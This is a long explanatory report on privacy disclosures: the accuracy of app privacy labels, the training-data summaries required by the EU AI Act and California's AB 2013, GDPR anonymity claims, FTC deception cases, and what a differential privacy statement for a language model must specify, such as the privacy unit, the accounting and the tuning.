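Some developers declare too much. Fawaz and co-authors (2023) found both over-reporting and under-reporting in a survey of 1.1 million Android apps. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) gives Instagram as an example of over-reporting and the messaging app Signal as an example of under-reporting. Declaring everything protects a developer against complaints but makes a careful app look as intrusive as a careless one.

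### Why developers get them wrong

The most common cause of inaccurate labels is code that the developer didn't write. Most apps include software development kits (SDKs), ready-made components from other companies that show ads, count users or send notifications. In the iPhone study, 97% of the undeclared data in games went to third parties. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of discrepancies to third-party code and 41% to the app's own code.

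Many SDK companies publish instructions for filling in Apple's label, but developers who follow them can end up publishing a false one. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 such guides against the data the SDKs sent and found that 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. AppsFlyer, a marketing company, told developers that it collected only approximate location, but its servers received precise GPS coordinates. Flurry, an analytics company, collected precise location from 76 apps, but its guide left location out of the data to declare.

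Other errors come from how developers interpret the label's definitions. An earlier interview study with 12 iPhone developers, summarised by Xiao and colleagues, found gaps in their knowledge of the privacy concepts the label relies on. Xiong and colleagues wrote to the developers of 119 Vision Pro apps. Ten replied, and half of them argued that the existing label already covered the data in question. One had sent a device's ID to an analytics company and considered this covered by "usage data", although Apple has a separate entry for device IDs. Another made an arguable case that a code used to measure advertising was not a device ID.

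Deliberate understatement is much harder to establish, because a recording of network traffic contains no evidence of motive. Xiao and colleagues found 347 developers who declared that they used data for "app functionality" when their apps used it for advertising. Users are more willing to share data for app functionality than for advertising, so these developers had a reason to lie, but some may have thought that advertising was part of how their app functions. The evidence is stronger for Appy Pie, a company that builds apps for small businesses. All 15 of its apps with inaccurate labels carried the declaration "Data Not Collected", and at least one of them sent users' precise location to a server that Appy Pie owned. Ignorance of someone else's code can't explain that app's false label, though carelessness might.

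Some developers also seem to exploit Apple's exemption for data that users give away while browsing the open web. A total of 169 apps opened the phone's browser and passed it private data in the web address. One of them, a Brazilian banking app, passed the user's exact coordinates to a web page, which then forwarded them to nine other domains, including those of advertising companies.

Encouragingly, none of the violations in the Vision Pro study involved raw readings from the headset's sensors. Apple's operating system processes the wearer's gaze and hand movements without exposing them directly to apps, and this protection works whether or not developers fill in the form correctly.

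### The case for labels

The accuracy studies themselves support the use of labels. Researchers could count the errors because Apple and Google make developers give definite answers in fixed categories. For example, a recording of an app's traffic can disprove a "Data Not Collected" label within three minutes. Looser documents are harder to refute. Facebook's guide for developers states that the company "may" receive certain contact, location and device information, which no traffic recording could disprove.

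When a label gives a definite answer, others can also act if that answer is false. Google told Mozilla that it makes developers correct any label it finds inaccurate, and some laws penalise false statements to consumers. It is unclear how often labels are corrected or developers penalised. Apple reproduced the Vision Pro findings, but Xiong and colleagues mention no action against any of the apps.

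Labels also make developers find out what their own software does. After receiving a letter from Xiong and colleagues, the developer of Alpenglow, an app that predicts sunsets, acknowledged that two SDKs were sending user IDs and corrected the label. Another developer promised a more precise label in the next release. Only these two of the 119 letters led to a correction or a promise of one, but without labels the developers would have had no claims to correct. Some developers may also have removed intrusive SDKs before they first filled in the form, though nobody knows how many.

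### Labels for datasets and labels derived from code

The Dataset Nutrition Label, which Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the idea to training data. It combines human-written descriptions, such as where the data came from, with statistics that software computes from the dataset. It is meant to reveal flaws in the data before anyone trains a model on it, and privacy is a minor concern. Like a datasheet, it can't show how much of the data a model will retain.

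Si, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Solution toward Transparent and Practical AI Regulation*, proposed a privacy label for open-source apps built on generative AI. Of the 148 such apps they examined, 18 had a privacy policy and two had a privacy label. Their label has 15 fields, including the underlying model, whether users can have their data deleted, and whether the app encrypts data. None of the fields covers the underlying model's training data.

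The more useful part of the proposal is Repo2Label, a program that fills in the label from the app's code and documentation, without relying on the developer's memory or honesty. A language model reads each file, proposes answers and copies out a passage as evidence for each one. The program checks that the passage occurs in the file and prompts the model again if it doesn't. It then merges the answers from all the files and keeps the evidence, so readers can check the passage behind an answer.

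To test the program, two researchers filled in the label by hand for 922 files from 29 apps. With the best settings, 81% of the program's answers were correct, and it found 88% of what the researchers had found. Eleven of the apps had a privacy policy, and the same figures for those policies were 15% and 11%.

This comparison favors the program because the fields include basic facts, such as the app's function and the underlying model, that a privacy policy has little reason to mention. A promise to delete data on request by email may also be genuine and leave no trace in the code. About a quarter of the program's positive answers on the fields about data rights were wrong.

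Code is also weaker evidence of how data is handled than it seems. Si and colleagues give a function called "deleteConversation" as an example of a "yes" for the right to deletion. The function sends a request to OpenAI's server to mark a conversation as not visible. The repository doesn't include the software that determines whether OpenAI then erases the conversation or only hides it. The researchers' answers count this as deletion, so a program that gave the same answer would be marked correct.

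### Which errors would recur on a model's label

Model developers would also lack knowledge of other people's work, and the problem would probably be worse than it is for app developers. A developer who fine-tunes an open model has little information except the original developer's model card, which may be as unreliable as an SDK company's guide. An app developer can check the guide by recording what the SDK sends, but nobody can record a pretraining run that another company has already finished.

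Model developers would misread definitions too, since the terms are harder than those in app labels. If app developers can't agree on what counts as a device ID, some model developers will enter an ε that covers single text sequences where the reader expects one that covers all of a person's data.

Model developers have a similar motive to app developers for deliberately understating their use of data, but they are less likely to be caught. An app has to send data over a network that its user controls, whereas a company trains a model on its own servers and outsiders see only the finished model.

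Other causes of error depend on how apps work. A correct label can become wrong within weeks if an update changes the app or an SDK starts collecting new data without the developer's knowledge. A released model's parameters and training history don't change. App developers also have to cover every version of their product in one label, including those for children and for paying customers, while a model's label has to describe only one training history.

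That history leaves records, so a label derived from code is more promising for models than for apps. The training software could fill in ε automatically, but it has no record of whether people agreed to the use of their data, so the developer would still have to supply that information.

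## What privacy disclosures does the law require of model developers?

None of the main disclosure rules in the EU or California requires a developer to publish ε, a privacy unit or the result of a memorisation test. The public documents they do require mostly cover where training data came from, and a developer can answer the questions about personal data in a sentence. European regulators expect much more evidence from a developer who claims that a model is anonymous, but it goes into a file the public doesn't see.

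| Instrument | What it requires about personal data in training | Who sees the answer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary | Whether the developer trained on its users' data, and a general description of other sources | Everyone | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice, Model Documentation Form | Any methods for detecting unsuitable sources, including unlawfully used personal data | EU and national authorities, on request | In force for companies that signed |
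| GDPR, as the EDPB reads it | Evidence for any claim that a model is anonymous | Data protection authorities | In force |
| California's AB 2013 | Whether the datasets include personal information | Everyone | In force, under challenge in court |
| US deception law | Nothing, but what a company does say must not mislead | Not applicable | In force |

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, to publish a summary of the training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training. Developers of free and open-source models must publish one too. A company that modifies someone else's model describes only the data it added.

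The notice discusses copyright holders first and privacy second. It expresses the hope that a summary will help people exercise their data protection rights by putting the information about scraped data and user data in one place.

The template uses the words "personal data" in two fields, both times as an example of the "nature of the content" that a developer might describe. The description "should indicate" the nature of the content for private datasets from third parties, but only "could include" it for the smaller public datasets. For large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data of their type, developers usually need to give only a name and a link. A developer who trained on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, therefore doesn't have to mention the personal data in it.

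A few other fields touch on privacy less directly:

- **User data.** The developer answers yes or no to two questions: whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, and whether it trained on data from its other products, such as email or social media.
- **Scraped data.** The developer describes the types of website it scraped, such as forums or personal blogs, and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. (Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.) Someone who posted on a small support forum probably won't find it there.
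- **Illegal content.** The developer describes in general terms how it removed illegal material. The instructions mention child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and copyright infringement, but not unlawfully collected personal data.
- **Other information.** In this optional box, developers can describe measures "before or after the training" that matter for people's legal rights. A DP statement would fit here, as would a memorisation rate.

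OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is one example of the result. The optional box contains "N/A". OpenAI says twice that it uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information", which is a process claim with no miss rate. The description of the private datasets should include the nature of the content, but OpenAI writes that the data spans "a diverse set of domains and contexts", which could describe almost any dataset.

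The answers on user data are confusing. OpenAI ticks "No" for data from interactions with the AI model and "Yes" for data from its other services or products, giving ChatGPT and Codex as examples. Presumably it took "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which the public couldn't use before its release. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that data from ChatGPT wasn't used.

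OpenAI also lists only types of site, such as "legal and government resources", although the template's instruction is to list domain names. The Commission's notice makes this instruction less clear by describing the same list as a "summarised narrative", which gives OpenAI a fairly weak argument for leaving the names out.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated four days before that power took effect. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Office will not check whether a particular work was in the training data, and the notice leaves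 it to other laws to determine whether the developer collected the data lawfully. The notice calls for accurate answers but describes no procedure for testing statements such as the one OpenAI makes about its filter.

### The form for authorities

Developers must also keep more detailed documentation, most of which stays private. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Boxes beside each item on the form show who may receive it: the AI Office, national authorities, or the businesses that build products on the model.

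In one item, the developer describes any methods it used to detect unsuitable data sources, and the examples of unsuitable content include "personal data leading to its unlawful processing". The recommended length is 400 words. The AI Office and national authorities receive the answer only if the AI Office requests it for a stated legal purpose, and they must keep it confidential. A hospital that wants to build on the model has no right to this item under the code. It does receive a description of how the developer cleaned and processed the data, which might mention a privacy filter, and tick boxes on where the data came from.

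The form has no field for differential privacy either. A developer who used DP-SGD could mention it under "training methodologies and techniques", which only authorities see. The item on unsuitable sources includes the words "if any", so a developer with no such methods can say so and still complete the form.

Developers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt from keeping this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of what they write in the form, but does not require it.

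### What a claim of anonymity requires

Data protection law, by contrast, doesn't prescribe a set form for disclosures. A developer who says a model is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, has to be able to prove it. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 sets out how national authorities should judge the proof.

The proof must show that the likelihood of obtaining anyone's personal data, through either direct extraction or queries, is insignificant. Direct extraction means working from the model's parameters, with little or no use of its chat window or other query interface.

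A chatbot company might add a filter that blocks any answer containing a phone number. This makes queries less likely to reveal phone numbers, but the EDPB points out that such measures may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. If the company then publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter.

Some models cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to reproduce a person's data. One example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice in order to imitate it.

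For other models, authorities look at how the developer designed the model and how well it resists attack. The design evidence includes the choice of sources, any filtering, the training method and any controls on outputs. For the training method, authorities should assess, "crucially", whether the developer used "appropriate and effective privacy-preserving techniques". The EDPB gives only one example, differential privacy (DP), and doesn't say what value of ε would be effective or what the privacy unit should be. It also says that the presence or absence of any one item on its list is not conclusive, so a DP guarantee is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary.

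Even if a model has a DP guarantee, authorities would have to weigh the guarantee's privacy unit, since the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant for each person. They should also check that the developer built the model as planned, for example by reading code review reports, which could reveal a bug in the code that adds the noise.

The EDPB is similarly cautious about attack tests. It lists membership inference, reproduction of training data and several kinds of reconstruction among the attacks a developer might test for, but warns that passing such tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

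The documentation it hopes to find is far more technical than anything in the AI Act template:

- the source addresses for each training dataset, with the measures taken to reduce the risk of identification
- the ratio of training data to model parameters, and an analysis of how this affects the model
- measurements of how likely it is that someone could re-identify a person with current techniques
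- reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results
- whatever the developer told the model's users, or the people in the data, about the remaining risks

This is the closest any of these instruments comes to requiring a test result. But the list describes what authorities should "ideally" find, and the developer gives that material to the authorities rather than publishing it. The list matters mainly to developers who claim anonymity. A developer who concedes that the model contains personal data doesn't have to show that it is anonymous, but the GDPR then applies to the model itself. If a developer claims anonymity without good evidence, an authority that isn't persuaded can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

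National authorities have since turned the opinion into more practical advice. In guidance published in July 2025, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, said it expects most developers who train on personal data and claim the model is anonymous to test it against re-identification attacks and document the results. The CNIL also said that the use of a product containing a model that isn't anonymous may fall outside the GDPR, even though the model itself does not, if the product's safeguards make extracting personal data sufficiently unlikely and the developer has tested those safeguards.

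The GDPR also gives people a right to information about how their data is used, whether or not anyone claims anonymity. The EDPB says that developers should make this information accessible and understandable. Anthropic explains in its *Model Training Notice* that it isn't looking for information about particular individuals, but openly acknowledges that some of its material "will incidentally contain personal information". This acknowledgement doesn't show whether the model can repeat that information.

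### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish documentation of their training data since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, if Californians can use them and the developer released them in 2022 or later. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the law isn't limited to the makers of large models. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model may also have to publish a summary. The law exempts only systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defense systems available only to the federal government.

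California's law on documenting generative AI training data lists twelve topics that a developer's "high-level summary" must cover, three of which concern privacy. The developer must state whether the datasets include personal information, whether they include aggregate consumer information (statistics about groups of consumers), and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why. The text, with its 2025 amendments, is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*.

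AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data includes personal information, so "yes" is a complete answer. They needn't say how much there is, what kind it is or whether the model memorised any. The law also takes its definition of personal information from California's consumer privacy law, which excludes much of what people have made public themselves. A home address that somebody posted on an open website may therefore not count, although one in a leaked customer file would.

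Early summaries contain little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a single page. OpenAI says that it takes steps to reduce personal information but that "some of our data may include" it. The statute requires developers to say whether the data does, and after training on trillions of tokens OpenAI surely knows. The summary also says that OpenAI cleans its data with "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy, but it doesn't describe the privacy steps.

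Anthropic's summary is similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), which says both companies stopped well short of dataset-specific details. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* says the format suggests little effort, points to stylistic habits of Claude, the company's chatbot, and concludes that developers aren't taking the law seriously. Style is poor evidence of authorship, and a chatbot could draft an accurate disclosure, but the complaint about effort is fair given how little the companies wrote.

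The third example is from xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, which published a summary while suing to overturn the law. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the summary also names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and material from third parties. The three companies' summaries differ more in presentation than in substance. Goodwin expects other developers to model their summaries on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. If they do, this level of detail may become the norm.

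AB 2013 contains no penalty. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it, and that California's justice department has requested money to do so. The duty to publish remains in force despite xAI's lawsuit. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law for the company. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. A ruling for xAI at this stage would only block enforcement against the company temporarily, and the constitutional questions would still have to be decided.

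### When a privacy claim is deceptive

A company that discloses more than the law requires must still be truthful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

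The FTC's case against Everalbum, which it settled in 2021, involved model training. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and told users that it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on. According to the FTC's complaint, the feature was on by default for most users, who couldn't turn it off until 2019. Everalbum also kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. It combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos it should have deleted, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, which can hurt a company whose product is a model more than a fine would.

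Avast, which makes antivirus software, told users that it would share their browsing data only in anonymous and aggregate form. The FTC alleged that an Avast subsidiary had sold detailed browsing records, with a unique identifier for each browser, to more than 100 other companies. In 2024 Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to delete the data it had passed to the subsidiary, along with any algorithms the subsidiary had derived from it. The same reasoning would apply to a developer who called a language model anonymous when it could still output people's phone numbers.

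A false differential privacy statement should be easier to challenge than most privacy claims because it is specific. If a developer advertises ε = 2 but its software added half the noise that the proof assumed, the statement is false and the error is visible in the training records. A claim such as "we take steps to reduce personal information" is true of any company that has made even a small effort to do so. Deception law can reach half-truths and misleading omissions, but generally not silence. So unless another law requires a specific answer, a cautious lawyer will advise the developer to say something vague.

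### Should the law require technical detail?

That incentive is the best argument for requiring developers to publish figures. If every summary had to include either ε, δ and the privacy unit or the words "no differential privacy", a regulator could act on a false statement, as it can with app privacy labels.

The Model Documentation Form calls for the amounts of energy and computation used in training, given to the AI Office to at least two significant figures, but it calls for only a prose description of personal data. A developer that can measure its energy use for the AI Office could presumably also measure the share of sampled training passages that its model repeats.

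Companies' main objection is trade secrecy. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI describes details of its datasets as "highly valuable" and says it keeps them in locations known only to staff who need access. It argues that forced disclosure would take its property without compensation, and that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California replies that xAI has not identified a single trade secret that it would have to publish under the law.

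xAI's argument has more force against naming sources than against publishing ε. A full set of privacy accounting inputs would reveal more than ε alone, including the batch size and the number of training steps. Even δ can hint at the size of the dataset. But the EU template already requires the size of the data, in very broad ranges, and a developer could round δ down to the nearest power of ten... at the cost of a slightly larger ε.

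Security is a better reason to hold back some test results. If a report includes the prompts that made a model recite medical records, readers could use them to extract the records again. The EDPB's approach avoids this risk by having the full report go to a regulator. But the risk doesn't justify withholding the overall rate and the name of the attack from the public, since neither would help an attacker much.

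Reporting ε costs little, but attack tests are more expensive. OpenAI can afford them, but AB 2013 has no size threshold, so a test requirement added to it could fall on a two-person company that fine-tuned an open model. The EU template asks small companies for a shorter list of domains, and a testing rule could make a similar allowance. Shared tools would also help, and the CNIL is working with French research and security bodies on a software library for testing how much models leak, in a project called PANAME.

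Readers may also not understand the figures. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI* (2025) reports that the California Assembly's privacy committee feared highly technical disclosures would defeat the purpose of the law, which prescribes no format. So far the summaries have been easy to read because they contain so little. The committee's concern would apply, though, to a value of ε given without explanation.

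In the United States, the courts may decide how much disclosure the law can require. xAI argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and wants the court to apply the strictest standard of review. California regards the summaries as factual product information, which the state has more freedom to require. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face" but considers the case worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews. In Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, supporters of the law who filed a brief in the case warn that a win for xAI would become "a roadmap for challenging every state AI transparency law".

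A requirement to publish ε would raise the same constitutional question, and xAI could argue that it compels even more speech. It might still be easier to defend than a requirement to publish a "high-level summary", because a short list of figures would have a clear limit. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That question is hard to answer under AB 2013 because the law's twelve topics are open-ended.

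## What must a differential privacy statement contain?

A law requiring every developer to publish ε would not be enough to let readers compare two models. ε limits how much the output of a computation can change when one unit of data changes, so it means little unless the developer also explains which computation and output it covers, and what counts as a unit and a change. When these differ, two developers can both truthfully publish ε = 2 and give the same person very different protection.

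Ponomareva and colleagues (2023) complained that work on private training often reported only ε and possibly δ, and they wrote a checklist of what else to publish. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) filled in this checklist for the language models in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*. These models predict the next word and learn from what people type. They run on the phone and have only about 6.4 million parameters.

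| Item | What the developer reports | Google's answer for Gboard |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Whom people have to trust | Google, to run the method correctly |
| Data accesses | Which uses of the private data the guarantee covers | One training run, but not tuning or the choice of the final version |
| Output | What the developer can release under the guarantee | Every intermediate model, as well as the final one |
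| Privacy unit | What counts as one item | All the data on one device |
| Neighbouring datasets | How two datasets may differ | Zeros take the place of one device's contribution |
| Accounting | The method and its assumptions | Two standard methods, assuming that each device takes part only a few times, with long gaps |
| Formal values | ε and δ, or equivalents, for the final model and for tuning | Values for each launched model, none for tuning |
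| Code | Open code, where possible | Core code and key parts of the training system are public |

Apart from the numbers, these answers are nearly the same as in two earlier Gboard papers.

### Trust and the protected output

In the central setting, a company holds the raw data, trains on it and adds the noise itself. In the local setting, each person's device adds noise before any data leaves it, as in the coin-flip survey about tax cheating. Two keyboard apps could both advertise ε = 4, but only the local one would protect people from the company. With the central app, a dishonest employee or a hacker on the company's servers could read the original data. However, the local setting reduces accuracy much more than the central one.

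Gboard's guarantee is central, even though people's text stays on their phones. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own text and sends back only the changes to the parameters, a method called federated learning. Google's server adds up the changes from thousands of phones and then adds the noise. The raw text is safer on the phones than it would be in a data center, but ε holds only if Google adds the noise properly.

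The statement must specify which output is protected, because a guarantee for one output may not cover another. If the developer adds noise during training, the guarantee covers the model's parameters, so the developer can publish the model or let people query it as often as they like. A developer can also leave the model unprotected and add noise only to its predictions. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the weakest form of protection, since the developer can share only the predictions. If the parameters leak, the guarantee described by the ε on the label no longer protects the training data.

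Intermediate models raise a similar problem. Some proofs get a smaller ε by assuming that nobody sees the model until training ends. That assumption would fail for Gboard, because Google sends partly trained models to phones in every round, and a phone's owner might inspect one. Google's guarantee covers all of these intermediate models.

### What counts as one unit

In the 2023 draft of their guidelines, Near and colleagues consider the privacy unit in many ways more important to real-world privacy than ε. Their example is a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. An attacker who knows everyone else's purchases wants to find out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. If the privacy unit is a single purchase, the noise only has to hide one latte, and the attacker can probably tell. The guarantee covers the customer's total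 only if the unit is everything one customer bought.

Training data has the same problem, with text in place of lattes:

| Unit | What it contains | Who gets weaker protection than the stated ε |
|---|---|---|
| Example | One row of a training batch, which in a language model is a fixed number of tokens | Anyone whose data fills several rows |
| Document | A whole email, article or medical note | Anyone who appears in several documents |
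| Device | Everything on one phone | Anyone with two phones |
| Person | Everything about one human being | Nobody, if the developer could really identify all of it |

Example-level protection is the easiest to provide, because DP-SGD clips the gradient of each example separately. For text, though, the developer chooses how long an example is. Splitting the training text into examples of 32 tokens protects much less at a given ε than splitting it into examples of 128.

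Two models that Ponomareva and colleagues mention show that comparing ε values can mislead when the units they protect differ in length. A version of BERT, an early language model, had ε = 5.36 for sequences of 128 tokens, and a version of T5, a later one, had ε = 6.06 for sequences of 626 tokens. BERT's ε is slightly lower, but a private letter of 600 tokens could fit into one T5 sequence and would fill about five BERT sequences, so BERT's bound for the whole letter would be 5 × 5.36, or about 27. (The two models count tokens somewhat differently, but not by enough to matter here.) Ponomareva and colleagues list the unit length for a third model, with ε = 6.7, as unknown, so nobody can do this calculation for it.

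A developer can instead treat all the pieces of a document as one unit. This works for a patient with one long medical report, but not for a patient with twelve reports. A document may also be about someone other than its author.

Protecting all of one user's data together is stronger still, and Near and colleagues recommend it as the safest default. For example, a customer may type the same account number in every conversation with a bank's assistant, so a model trained on those conversations could memorise the number even if no single conversation affected the training much. If the unit of protection is the customer, the guarantee covers all of that customer's conversations together.

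The difficulty is deciding which data belongs to whom. In their later guide, Ponomareva and colleagues discuss a collection of emails. If the developer assigns each email only to its sender, secrets in the emails a person received may have no protection. Assigning each email to its sender and all its recipients, then keeping only a few emails per person, perhaps two, protects people better but discards a lot of data.

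Even then, the unit is an account, not a person. To protect people exactly, a developer would need a dataset that correctly labels each example with everyone connected to it, and such datasets almost never exist. Some people have two accounts, and some families share one. If five relatives each write about a cousin's illness, the cousin's secret is in the data of five accounts, and the cousin may not have an account.

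Some companies define the unit of privacy as one user's data from a fixed period. Facebook released statistics on people's movements with ε = 2 for each user's data from one day. For someone whose phone sent data for 30 days, the bound for the month is ε = 60, which is much weaker. A daily unit can hide a single visit to a clinic, but not a pattern of weekly visits. Microsoft has described training models with ε = 4 for everything a user contributed in six months. This protects people much better than Facebook's ε = 2 because it covers a much longer period.

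A unit can also be too large to be practical. Hospitals that pool their records might each want all their patients protected as a group, which would make each hospital one unit. But training a language model with differential privacy typically takes tens of thousands of units, and few projects can recruit that many hospitals.

The developer should also specify whether the guarantee covers the whole example or only its label. If a model learns to predict a diagnosis from a patient's notes, a label-only guarantee protects the diagnosis but not the notes. It also requires less noise, so the model can look surprisingly accurate for its ε.

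Gboard's unit of privacy is the device. For someone with one phone, this is the same as protecting the person. A family that shares a phone gets stronger protection because the guarantee covers all of them at once, while someone who types on a phone and a tablet gets weaker protection because it covers each device separately.

### How protection weakens with many units

How much less follows from the definition. Suppose that a person has k units in the dataset. Call the full dataset D₀, remove the units one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on, and end with D_k, which contains nothing from this person. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so the guarantee applies to each step. The first step gives:

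Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

The same inequality limits Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] in terms of D₂. Substituting it gives:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ·(1 + e^ε)

After k steps, the result is:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] + δ·(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The argument also works in the other direction, starting from D_k, so the best guarantee it gives the person replaces ε with kε and δ with the whole sum. The first value grows in proportion to k, but the second grows exponentially, because each step multiplies the allowance carried over from earlier steps.

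Ponomareva and colleagues consider a case with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴. If each user contributes up to 20 examples, the bound for a user is ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Their formula is slightly looser than the sum above, which gives δ = 3.7 × 10⁻⁸. With both formulas, ε is 40, which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷.

VaultGemma, with ε = 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, does worse. For someone with ten sequences in the data, the bound is ε = 20 and δ ≈ 0.008. With thirteen, δ exceeds 1, so the inequality rules nothing out, because no probability can exceed 1. Thirteen sequences hold roughly 10,000 words, which an active forum user can write in a few weeks.

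A reader who has only ε and δ can't derive any guarantee for such a person, though this doesn't show that VaultGemma leaks their posts. The developer knows the noise level, the sampling rate and the number of steps, and can usually calculate a better bound because the protection from Gaussian noise weakens gradually. The developer is therefore the right one to calculate and publish the bound for a whole user.

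To turn a privacy statement about examples into one about people, the developer needs to limit k, the number of examples from each person. One way is to keep a random selection of each person's examples and discard the rest. Without a limit, a statement about examples implies nothing definite about people, because one person may have contributed thousands of them.

### Adding, removing or replacing a unit

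Developers also have to define how neighbouring datasets differ. Under the add-or-remove definition, one dataset has a unit that the other lacks. Under replace-one, the datasets are the same size but differ in one unit. Zero-out, which Google uses for Gboard, substitutes a blank for one unit and offers about the same protection as add-or-remove.

At the same ε, a replace-one guarantee is roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. By the argument above with k = 2, a model with ε = 2 under add-or-remove has only ε = 4 under replace-one. If two statements both give ε = 2 but omit which definition they use, one model may have about twice the protection of the other.

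DP-SGD shows where the factor of two comes from. It clips each example's gradient to a length of at most C, so removing an example shifts the sum of the gradients by at most C. Replacing an example can shift the sum by as much as 2C, if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions. The developer needs twice the noise to hide this larger shift equally well.

The equivalence is only rough because replace-one doesn't hide the size of the dataset. A program that publishes the exact number of patients in a clinic's records satisfies replace-one with ε = 0, since replacing a patient never changes the count. The same program has no meaningful guarantee under add-or-remove.

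### The data used for tuning

Private training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the clipping limit, so developers usually train many versions and keep the best. If they use private data to choose, the choice can reveal information about that data. For example, suppose a hospital tries two learning rates, and the higher one works better only when a particular patient with an unusual history is in the data. Anyone who knows this and sees the higher rate in the model card can infer that the patient was in the data.

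Two developers can report the same ε even though one tuned on a public dataset and the other tuned on patient records and counted only the last run. To include the tuning, the second developer could add up the ε values of all the runs. Twenty runs at ε = 2 give a total of 40, which is safe but very pessimistic. Ponomareva and colleagues cover tighter methods, including one in which the number of trials is random. They also count the search for a good model design, and any statistics the developer calculates before training, as uses of the data.

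In its statement for Gboard, Google writes, "We do not account for hyperparameter tuning". The statement also doesn't account for the choice of the final version, which Google made using accuracy measurements and trials on users' phones. Figures from McMahan and colleagues give a sense of how much this omits. For Brazilian Portuguese, they compare three training runs, with ε values of 1.32, 1.25 and 0.98. A phone that took part in all three has a combined bound of 3.55, whereas the model that Google launched has an ε of about 1.2.

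A guarantee for "a single training run" also doesn't cover earlier models. In Spain, Google replaced an ε = 9.01 model with an ε = 4 model. People who join later get a stronger guarantee, but a phone that helped train both models has a combined ε bound of about 13. Replacing the old model can't undo what it revealed, because it had already reached people's phones.

 A developer who publishes ε is offering a proof, and the proof doesn't extend to this part.

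### Pretraining on "public" data

When a developer applies DP only to fine-tuning, the guarantee doesn't cover pretraining, which is a much larger gap than leaving out hyperparameter tuning. Such developers treat the web text used in pretraining as public, so they don't count its use as an access to private data.

In *Position* (2022), Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini question whether a model pretrained on public web data and then fine-tuned with differential privacy should count as differentially private. A public web page may contain information that the people it describes never wanted to be public, such as a phone number from an old CV or an address posted by an angry former partner. If a developer pretrains on that page and then fine-tunes on customers' emails at ε = 1, the guarantee covers the emails but not the page. The researchers warn that advertising such a model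 as "private" could harm people and erode the public's trust in differential privacy.

They also doubt that the method works as well as it seems to. Researchers usually test it on standard benchmarks, which may show little about how well it works in sensitive fields, such as medicine, that are poorly represented on the web. And pretraining helps most with the largest models, which are too big to run on people's own devices. To use one, people have to send their private data to a company with bigger computers, so the result could be a net loss of privacy.

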